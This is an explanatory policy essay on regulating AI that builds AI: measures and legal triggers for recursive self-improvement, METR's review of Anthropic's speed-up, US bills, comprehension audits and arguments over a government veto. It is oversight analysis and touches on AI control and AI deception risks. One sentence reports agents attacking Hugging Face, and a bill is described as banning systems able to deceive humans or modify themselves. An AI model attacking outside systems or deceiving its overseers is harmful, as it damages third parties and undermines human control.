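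Developers hold most of this data, and some of it is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments begin with confidential reporting on AI's role in major decisions, attempts at subversion, how computing power is divided, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Companies might report these as industry-wide totals to protect their secrets, but officials could not tell from a total which company to review.

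The spending measure is the easiest to calculate, because companies already keep the accounts, but it is also easy to misread. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on the rest of its research budget, so computing's share is 80 percent. If chip prices rise by a quarter and nothing else changes, the share rises to 83 percent even though AI is doing no more of the work.

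The paper recommends reading the measures together. If AI took part in more major decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, officials would have more reason for concern than either figure alone would give them. Many of the measures also record automation only after it has happened, so a worrying trend may appear only when there is little time left to respond.

### Why a high share of AI-written code can mean modest progress

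Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI already writes at least 75 percent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Infobae reported from Anthropic's securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

Claude's share of research as a whole is smaller. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises and approves the result. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

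METR measures ability instead of use. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

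None of these figures measures the speed of AI progress. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes four hours, but the other work still takes 60, so the project takes 64 hours and is about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only about 1.7 times faster. A company could therefore go from having AI write most of its code to having it write all of it, and its research would barely speed up.

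By the same arithmetic, progress could also jump while the share of AI-written code stays the same. If AI then halved the time for everything except coding, the project would take 34 hours, and the speed-up would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9 times. An official who watched only the code figures would see no change. Chan and colleagues warn of a similar case in which one human task, such as setting research direction, holds back an otherwise automated process. When AI takes over that task, progress could accelerate sharply even though the measures of automation barely move.

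The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. They will probably do more of whatever has become faster, such as trying ideas that once took too long to code. This could raise the speed-up, but many of those ideas need experiments, which require computers. The securities filing suggests that code output can grow much faster than progress. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while METR's best estimate is that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

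### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR based that estimate on interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees and on data about test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

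The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier models scored too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, and another is that rival developers tune their models more closely to the tests. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so it may not hold for messier work.

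METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. This caution is sensible, because progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

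A legal threshold would have to specify whether it applied to the overall pace of progress or only to the part of the speed-up that AI caused. If progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI's contribution is, on a simple reading, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic would then have crossed a twofold threshold for overall pace but not a twofold threshold for AI's contribution. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so the company might soon cross both.

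### What turns a measure into a trigger

A measure becomes a trigger when a rule sets a threshold, requires the developer to report crossing it, and specifies in advance what happens next. Without a specified response, officials would learn that the threshold had been crossed but would still have to argue about what to do.

AI companies have written their own thresholds, which Chan and colleagues collected as of early 2026. Anthropic's applied when a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. OpenAI set its "High" level for self-improvement at a model that would help as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Google DeepMind recommended strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. A company that reaches one of its thresholds is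 supposed to strengthen its precautions, but the company both wrote the threshold and decides whether it has been met.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard that judgement can be. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR read. The company's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one leading indicator.

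In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might well have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement was about whether a warning was due, and nobody can reliably tell a value just below the threshold from one just above it, such as 1.97 from 2.03, with present tools. A law could avoid this problem by requiring a report as soon as it is plausible that a developer has crossed the threshold.

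The burden of proof matters here, as it does for a veto. METR's confidence interval for the index ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so officials could not use it to show that a company had passed a threshold of two, nor could the company use it to show that it was still below two. Who should have to prove their case, and how strongly, depends on what happens when the threshold is crossed. If the only result is an outside review, a plausible crossing could be enough, because a false alarm would only take up some staff time and expose some secrets. Ordering a company to stop using its newest model for research would burden it far more and would call for stronger proof.

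The company also keeps working during a review. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, and at the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models would have improved in that time as much as they once did in 22 weeks. Officials could shorten a review by keeping assessors inside the company permanently, or they could limit the most sensitive uses of a model until the assessors finished. Such limits would amount to a brief veto over internal deployment.

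A fixed threshold would go out of date quickly. Suppose Congress set it at a time horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week. If the 27-hour figure kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach 40 hours in late January 2027, probably before a new law could take effect. They would reach 160 hours, about a month of work, in late August. An agency could update the threshold faster than Congress could, but developers would be less certain about the rule.

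In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. But some researchers doubt that any clear line would work. One of the 25 warned, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. This is a good objection to a rule that halts development based on one number. It is weaker against a rule that starts a review, since reviewers can consider what the number doesn't measure.

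Bodkin and colleagues mention proposals that would avoid the measurement problem: a compulsory delay before a company may use any new model for AI research, and a cap on the computing it devotes to capabilities research. These rules would apply to every frontier developer, so nobody would have to establish that a self-improvement loop had begun. They would also slow companies whose models were contributing little to AI research.

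### Which proposals would set a legal trigger?

Two bills in Congress deal directly with AI systems that build AI. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), introduced in the House in August, would collect information from developers that volunteer for federal testing. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw systems with certain abilities. The table compares them with the other current approaches.

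| Approach | What would count as a sign | What would follow | Does it set a legal trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Nothing specified | NIST would assess trends | No, it gathers information |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Indicators that CAISI would develop | CAISI would advise policymakers | No, it gathers information |
| Anthropic's framework | A finding of significant catastrophic risk | Fines or limits on deployment | Yes, if lawmakers adopt its enforcement powers, but the trigger is risk and not the amount of automation |
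| Sanders–Casar bill | Any one of six "precursor" traits | A ban, with criminal penalties | Yes |
| Casar's narrower ban | Not yet defined | A ban on RSI | It would, but Casar has described only the idea |
| Companies' own frameworks | Thresholds that each company writes | Precautions that each company chooses | Not directly |

The last row needs a qualification, because under California's SB 53 a large developer could be fined for ignoring a self-improvement threshold that it wrote into its published framework. This is the closest thing to a legal trigger now in force in the United States, but a company can avoid it by promising less in its framework. The four categories that OpenAI promised to rate in its SB 53 framework do not include self-improvement by name, although loss of control may overlap with it.

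George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote the Monitoring Act to work through CAISI's testing agreements. It would bar the director of NIST from signing a new agreement for pre-release testing unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped build the model. Officials could ask for any measure of this that the company already kept "in the ordinary course of business", an estimate of how much of the work AI did without human review, and the method used to make the estimate. The tests would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research on its own.

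MeriTalk reported that Harrigan's office described participation as voluntary and said the bill would create no new mandates for AI companies. A developer could therefore refuse the condition, but the director would then have to turn down the whole agreement, and CAISI would lose the chance to test that developer's model for hacking or biological dangers. The condition gives officials some leverage over companies that want a federal evaluation, but it also puts the officials' existing access at risk. It concerns the history of a model that the company has submitted, so it would reveal little about a model kept for internal use.

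The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. The signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The Monitoring Act would provide some of the measurement this effort needs, but no way to slow AI development. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill, H.R. 10180, only as introduced. Republican Senator Jim Banks has also called for voluntary federal testing for self-improvement, according to LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*.

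OpenAI would go further than the Monitoring Act. It wants CAISI to urgently develop "methodologies, benchmarks, and indicators" for RSI, and it wants developers to share their measurements. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check those measurements and examine highly capable models in internal use. These assessments would be compulsory above certain capability thresholds, which OpenAI does not specify. CAISI would tell policymakers whether more safeguards seemed warranted, but no result would oblige anyone to act.

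OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this order, since a law cannot sensibly set a threshold for an indicator that nobody has developed. Congress could still decide part of the response now, for example by requiring CAISI to publish a threshold within a year and giving officials access to internal models at any company that crosses it.

Anthropic's framework includes automated research among the four risks it tests for, but the agency could restrict a model on that ground only after a finding of significant catastrophic risk. If an evaluator found that Claude had tripled the speed of Anthropic's research but that the company had every model under control, the agency would have no violation to act on. This rule makes sense if faster research is dangerous only through its effects, but it gives little protection if the main danger is that the next model will arrive before anyone has learned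 to control it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, takes the opposite approach and targets the ability itself. It would ban superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also ban systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions.

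The first trait on the list concerns recursive self-improvement most directly. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes it as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The ban would stop anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even internally. People who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

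Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that this would outlaw today's frontier models. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September statement that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A court could read the clause more narrowly and require a system to automate the whole process, which no company says its models do. But the words "greatly accelerate" would still apply, and the bill does not say how much acceleration counts, so developers who risk prison cannot tell whether METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration would qualify.

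If the broad reading is right, the trait would work as an immediate ban on current frontier models instead of a warning about future ones. That may suit the sponsors, who also want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced models and get final approval before releasing them. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach.

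In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The definition would be the most important part of a narrower law. A definition that covered any AI help in building AI would halt most coding at the leading companies, while one that covered only AI improving itself with no people involved might not affect anything they now do.

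### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues observe that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their use of AI in research, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would lead to limits. They also criticise Chan and colleagues' measures for not specifying what value would show excessive risk. They propose testing the people responsible for the research instead. They quote an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

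In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor would choose a piece of research, such as a new training method or a large experiment, and study it before questioning the people responsible. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers. At least one of them would have to understand each important aspect of the design, the code and the decisions behind it. The auditor would not expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because researchers in general can't do that yet.

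Suppose AI agents rewrote the software that trains Petrel, and an auditor asked why the new version discarded a fifth of the data. If nobody on the team knew, the team would probably fail. The company would then have to pause Petrel's release and internal use until the team could explain the work. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the company might have to withdraw earlier releases. Staff could appeal to a review board, but the pause would continue during the appeal.

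Auditors could check a random sample of contributions rather than all of them. If the responsible staff failed to understand a quarter of the contributions, 17 audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such case. If they failed to understand only one in 20, 17 audits would have a 58 percent chance, and auditors would need 90 to reach 99 percent. These figures assume that failures are independent and that an auditor always recognises one. Auditors could improve their chances by choosing work that showed little sign of human review.

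Unlike most of the others, this proposal has a clear threshold and a named response. It also applies before release and to internal models. But it measures human understanding, and a team that understood its work perfectly could still build a dangerous model quickly. The paper found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, which is evidence of the problem but doesn't show that audits would fix it. The auditors would also need to be as expert as the researchers they questioned, and they would come from the same small pool as CAISI's recruits.

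Bodkin and colleagues propose that companies write the audits into their own safety frameworks, which means a company could decline or soften the rules. If a law required the audits, the regulator could serve as the review board, and a failed audit would become a legal trigger.

### Who supplies the numbers

Developers have reasons to distort the figures in either direction. To attract customers, investors and staff, a company may exaggerate how much its AI can do. But if a high figure could trigger a review or a ban, the company would have reason to report a low one. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

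A company could sometimes understate how much of its AI research is automated without lying. If an agent writes 100 lines of code and an engineer changes one, the company could credit AI with 99 lines or describe the whole change as joint work. It could also require a person to approve every experiment, even if that person clicks through hundreds a day. Without standard definitions, two companies doing the same work could report very different levels of automation.

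Even a candid company can produce weak evidence. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its research relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected in particular to a staff survey because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and people's difficulty in judging such things accurately. Anthropic published a fuller report in August, but METR's review still found the report's claims about the early-warning threshold too confident.

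Independent assessors can correct such mistakes only if they see the data, and developers control what the public then learns. METR reports that Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing the details of a successful method for automating research could spread the process that officials want to watch. But it would not justify withholding those details from a government body with proper security. CAISI could receive the full evidence and publish only whether a company had crossed the threshold.

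OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the indicators with AI companies, so the companies would also influence which ones it chose. CAISI would struggle to do this without them, because they know how the research works and hold most of the data. But companies will tend to favour measures on which they expect to look safe. To limit this, CAISI could choose the definitions and thresholds before it saw any company's results, and let outside assessors choose their own samples of code, logs and decisions.

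Records are harder to manipulate when officials can check them against other sources. Companies track their computing use closely because it is expensive, and officials could compare the reported totals with suppliers' bills. They could also compare a company's reports with its statements to investors. A developer that reported automation in a securities filing but denied it to CAISI would have to explain the difference. There are fewer ways to check surveys and permission lists.

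Under the Monitoring Act, officials could ask for the measures that a developer keeps in the ordinary course of business, so a company could disclose less by keeping fewer of them. It would still have to provide an estimate if asked, but officials would have little to check it against. Congress could fix this by requiring every frontier developer to keep a few specific records, starting with how it divides its computing and how much AI work goes ahead without human review.

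## Should a government hold a veto over AI models?

Good records would let officials see what AI companies are doing, but officials would still need legal power to stop a company from releasing a model they thought dangerous. Supporters of a veto argue that some harms are too large to leave to the company's judgement and a later lawsuit. Opponents expect that a government with this power will block some models for bad reasons and keep others blocked for too long.

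### When a warning is not enough

Sexton and Amodei both compare frontier models with cars, medicines and other products that can kill people. Their argument is strongest for harms that nobody can undo. A court can make the developer of Petrel, the imaginary model that can attack hospital software, pay for a week of cancelled operations, but it cannot revive the victims of an epidemic, and no company could afford to compensate for one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, which makes the expected damage $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its owners' expected loss is only $1 billion, and they would still gain from the release if it earned them $3 billion.

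Lyons (2026) would rely on lawsuits anyway. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, he argues that each case reveals which capabilities and design choices injure people, and that industry standards can grow out of the results. This works well for harms that are frequent and limited in size. But courts can learn only after people have been injured, and the first injury could be an epidemic. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for federal testing that prevents harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Yet if a model did badly on a test, OpenAI's blueprint would leave the public relying mostly on publicity, customers and courts.

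Competition gives a company another reason to discount a warning. Suppose two developers would each like to spend a month repairing their safeguards, but neither will wait while the other sells. Without a rule, both release. Lyons answers that Anthropic needed no mandate to hold back Claude Mythos Preview after finding the danger in its own tests. That is real evidence of restraint, but Mythos was ahead of its rivals at hacking, so Anthropic probably risked less by waiting than a company with a competitor one week behind would. An emergency order against a single model would not fully solve the problem, because the rival could keep selling. Anthropic's proposed rule of consistent treatment comes closer, because an agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

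Most of the people at risk have also never agreed to it. Patients in a hacked hospital, unlike Petrel's customers, have not accepted its terms of service. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate in New York. Voters in both parties thought the American public should decide the future of AI, instead of Silicon Valley billionaires. This is a good argument for democratic control, but a legislature could exercise that control by choosing disclosure instead of a veto. A veto held by one cabinet member, as under the FRONTIER Act, would also give the public only an indirect say.

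### Political pressure

*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, Center for Data Innovation) argues that technical decisions become political once a company needs permission. Castro's example is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which he says would have gone differently if the government could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel 2026, James Madison Institute) similarly argues that officials who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions. They might start by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

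Supporters can reply that the Fable 5 directive came without a statutory veto. Sexton and Anthropic both want an orderly process to replace improvised power. Just after losing access to its own model, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statute, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). This reply works only if a new law also restricts the improvised powers, and the FRONTIER Act would restrict them only for imminent catastrophic risks. Sexton also concedes that a future administration could misuse CAISI's authority over releases.

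The safeguards in these proposals would make an openly political order hard to defend. A law limited to a few catastrophic risks gives officials no basis for blocking a model over its opinions, and a hearing forces them to produce evidence. But officials could still investigate one company harder than another. A company that will need a favourable decision in three months might soften its model's answers about the president without anyone asking. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who expects companies to "perform for decision makers". This pressure is greatest under prior approval, because a company needs consent for every release, whereas under an emergency order the government has to act first and justify its decision.

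Loesel also uses China as a warning. He describes its algorithm registry and safety reviews as light requirements that at first applied after launch, but regulators later began withholding approval from models that did not satisfy them. If he is right, a visibility requirement could also become a veto. American companies could ask a court to stop an agency from exceeding its statutory authority, but a company that depends on officials' goodwill might not sue.

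A veto may also make testing less informative. A developer has reason to volunteer less information if it expects candor to keep its model off the market. Congress could compel access and punish false statements, as Anthropic proposes, but a penalty for lying does not make engineers mention weaknesses that evaluators didn't ask about.

### Delay, defenders and foreign models

The Fable 5 directive is a real example of what people can lose when a government blocks a model. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the directive barred everyone who was not an American national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic then suspended both models for all users. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after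 imposing them. It is unknown how many attacks the defenders would have prevented in that time.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, gives further reasons to worry about delay in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Anthropic had released Fable with very tight safeguards, and he thinks large-scale use would have shown the company how to loosen them safely. He argues that an economy benefits from a general-purpose technology only when many people can try it. He also fears that only the government and a few powerful companies will have the best models.

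The usual remedy for delay, Sexton's early access for defenders of critical infrastructure, would create the privileged group that Ball fears. It would reduce the harm from delay only for those officials think to include, and would not help a small clinic or a foreign hospital left off the list.

Ball's point about lost revenue is stronger when a delay affects one developer than when it affects all of them. Suppose a model earns most of its money in the six months before a rival overtakes it. If only that model is blocked for a month, the developer loses about a sixth of that period. If every developer has to wait a month for each release, the six months start later but are just as long. The developer still pays for idle computers and receives its income later, but a predictable delay for everyone costs it much less than a surprise order against it alone.

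Foreign developers might not wait, though. Castro expects American companies to bear the burden while determined attackers download open-weight models released abroad. Sexton's rule would cover any developer that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, including foreign companies, but it would not stop those downloads. A veto on an American model therefore delays attackers only until downloadable models catch up. If that takes nine months, blocking Petrel for three months would give hospitals time to repair their software, but blocking it for a year would leave defenders without it for three months after attackers had an equivalent. Expiry dates could limit this problem, but the FRONTIER Act allows unlimited renewals, so a block could outlast its usefulness.

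Castro would instead put the effort into fixing insecure software, which attackers exploited long before frontier AI. Those repairs are worth making under any policy, but they take time, and blocking a model can provide that time. His alternative is weaker for biological weapons because the human body can't be patched like software.

### Is a model like a drug, an aircraft or a book?

Lyons objects to the comparison with drugs. A drug's chemistry is fixed, and testers can estimate its risks. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and an almost unlimited range of inputs, so he thinks it has many dangers that nobody can foresee or assign a probability to. Developers still cannot eliminate hallucinations (confident false statements), even with full access to their own models. He concludes that an official certificate would offer at most a false sense of security.

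This is a strong objection to requiring companies to prove that a model is safe. It is weaker against blocking a model that has already shown a specific danger, since testers can demonstrate that Petrel breaks into hospital software without predicting everything else it might do. A FRONTIER Act order requires a finding of danger, so it mostly avoids the problem. Of the four violations in Anthropic's framework, the one that depends on a finding of significant risk also mostly avoids it, and the other three concern missing or inadequate evaluations. Sexton's question is whether a model is safe to release, so the objection still applies to it. He acknowledges that a favourable answer is an assessment, not a scientific fact, and his clearances would expire, which would limit how long people relied on that answer.

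Drug and aircraft regulators have delayed safe products and approved unsafe ones. The Food and Drug Administration spared the United States most of the thalidomide disaster by holding up the drug's approval. But Sexton points out that the same agency did not approve one sunscreen ingredient until June 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. Long reviews also don't guarantee correct decisions. Castro says the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, yet the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes.

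None of these cases gives an error rate for drug or aircraft approval, let alone for AI. The aviation figure is also a poor forecast for a review that the law limits to 45 or 90 days. But with AI, as in these cases, wrongly approving a product would probably be a more visible mistake than wrongly delaying one. When a regulator clears a dangerous product, its victims and their families can complain, while people who would have benefited from a delayed product often never find out. That gives officials a reason to be too cautious, though AI companies losing billions of dollars would complain more effectively than people waiting for sunscreen.

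Castro considers models closer to software, publishing or speech. The United States generally punishes fraud or defamation after publication instead of requiring approval beforehand. He adds that even the narrow system for checking books by former national security officials has caused years of disputes. His argument is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights for others to study, and weaker when a company runs a service that breaks into computers for a customer, because the government would then be restricting an action. It is unsettled how courts would separate speech from action in these cases.

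Basing a veto on a model's hacking or biological capabilities would help a government defend it against a free-speech challenge, because the law would not single out opinions. The government's case would be weaker if companies had to wait a long time to get before a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, a free-speech claim could become the quickest way into court, because only a constitutional challenge can suspend a provisional order. Some free-speech disputes could arise even without a veto, since a company might object to publishing criticism from the government that it thought was wrong.

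### Who gains from the companies' proposals?

Large companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but 4 percent for one with $500 million. Lyons warns that licensing can keep startups out and push the remaining companies towards similar products. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues more broadly that licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power.

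Revenue and spending thresholds address the cost to startups but do little for a company just above them. They also don't answer Howard's objection, because the largest companies could still end up as the only ones allowed to offer the strongest models.

Lyons accepts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was sincere about safety when he asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. But he recalls the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition". By 2026 OpenAI had proposed compulsory testing that gave the government no power to block a model. Self-interest can explain both positions, since licensing would have protected an early leader and the 2026 plan would protect fast releases. Possible self-interest is a reason to examine the details of both proposals, but it can't settle which is better.

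OpenAI would gain in other ways from its plan. Under a single national system, it would not have to follow different state rules, and restricting federal purchases to evaluated models would favour companies that already work with CAISI. Other provisions would burden it, including outside audits and liability without a blanket safe harbour. In August it also asked California for a stricter law after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

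Anthropic's proposal deserves the same suspicion. The company already publishes risk reports and lets outsiders review them, so making both compulsory would probably cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic. The proposal's safeguards would also have protected Anthropic from an order like the Fable 5 directive. Against that suspicion, Anthropic wants fines that rise with a company's global revenue and says that compliance should not give a developer immunity from lawsuits. It also kept asking for a government veto after the government had suspended Anthropic's own model. But its framework makes the veto optional, so its public support for one commits it to less than it might seem.

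Much of the public shares the suspicion. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43 percent of adults surveyed in June thought the industry's proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

### What polls show about compulsory testing

Americans support compulsory testing by wide margins, but few polls have precise questions about a veto. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gives the full wording of its survey in *AI Toplines* (2026). The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey in which people received a briefing and arguments from both sides before giving their views.

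| Survey and sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Should government review before release be voluntary or required? | 22% voluntary, 65% required, 14% not sure |
| Same survey | Should government rely mostly on companies' tests, or create a formal review "before they can be widely released"? | 20% companies' tests, 68% formal review, 12% not sure |
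| Verasight, 1,690 adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Should the federal government have authority to block a system "if it is found to pose a risk"? | 80% support |
| Same survey | Who should generally have the final say when government and companies disagree about safety? | 49% government, 16% companies, 35% not sure |
| Program for Public Consultation, 1,202 adults, 30 July–7 August 2025 | Should AI that makes decisions affecting people's lives have to pass a government test before use? | 79% in favour |

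The first question leaves out what happens to a model that does badly, so OpenAI's plan would satisfy the 65 percent who wanted required review. The second compares AI review with drug review and comes closer to asking about prior approval. Verasight asked directly about a veto, but its question left out any downsides and covered any risk, however small. About a third of people said they were unsure when Verasight's other question gave them that option.

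Wording matters within a single survey too. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question. The lowest figure, still a majority, came from a question about testing for national security risks, which mentioned that critics feared too much government influence and slower American development. In the Maryland survey, most people favoured the test even though between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing. That survey concerned AI used in areas such as hiring and health care, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier models.

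The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a June and July survey of a random sample of 1,320 adults, found that 68 percent thought government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent thought it had done too much.

Poll respondents have not had to weigh the hardest trade-offs. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults in late September, 81 percent put safety before innovation and 69 percent said staying ahead of China was important. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how they would rank safety against staying ahead of China. People can also support a power without trusting the officials who would use it. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56 percent said they did not know enough, 30 percent chose the government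 and 14 percent chose Anthropic. AI may also matter little in elections. In the September poll that Gold reported, 1,502 registered voters ranked it last among 13 issues.

### Ball's alternative: check the company

Ball wants the government to license private auditors, who would examine frontier developers as companies instead of approving their models. He and Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), before Ball joined the White House. In his 2026 essay, he argues that models are too numerous and change too quickly to be a good unit of regulation. In the future, their weights might change daily or differ for each user. A company's decisions about internal use also matter, and a test of one finished product can miss them.

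The auditors would start with the safety frameworks that companies already write, checking whether each company followed its own and how it controlled the use of AI to build better AI. Separate bodies could specialise in cyber risks, biological risks and self-improvement. Ball prefers private auditors because they can pay more than government, buy computers faster and perhaps win acceptance abroad. National security agencies could still test models for the threats they understand best.

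Critics object that such auditors would only check a company against its own promises. Ball calls this objection legitimate but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading companies are best placed to try, and that auditors working inside several of them would learn which practices should become common rules. This is a reasonable way to develop standards, but it gives less protection in the meantime, especially from a company that starts with a weak framework.

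The plan's strength depends on what happens when a company loses its certificate. Ball suggests that government could buy only from certified companies or give them some protection from lawsuits, and he expects insurers and large customers to avoid uncertified ones. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes an earlier version that would protect certified developers from all tort claims over other people's misuse, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. That would weaken the lawsuits Lyons relies on, and Anthropic's framework rejects such protection.

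Ball also says that government could require the largest companies to be certified in order to operate. That would be a veto over a whole company, which is more severe than a veto over one model. If an auditor found Petrel's safeguards inadequate, officials could not block Petrel alone, but withdrawing the certificate might shut down every product its developer sold. Officials would hesitate to use so drastic a power, and the developer would know it. The threat would be more believable if officials could restrict a licence to certain activities, but they would then be back to making decisions about individual models.

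Besides his upcoming job at OpenAI, Ball discloses an affiliation with Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of auditor. His plan would suit companies that want to avoid model approvals. It would also let outsiders examine those companies' internal AI research, which most pre-release tests would not.

### Visibility first, a veto later

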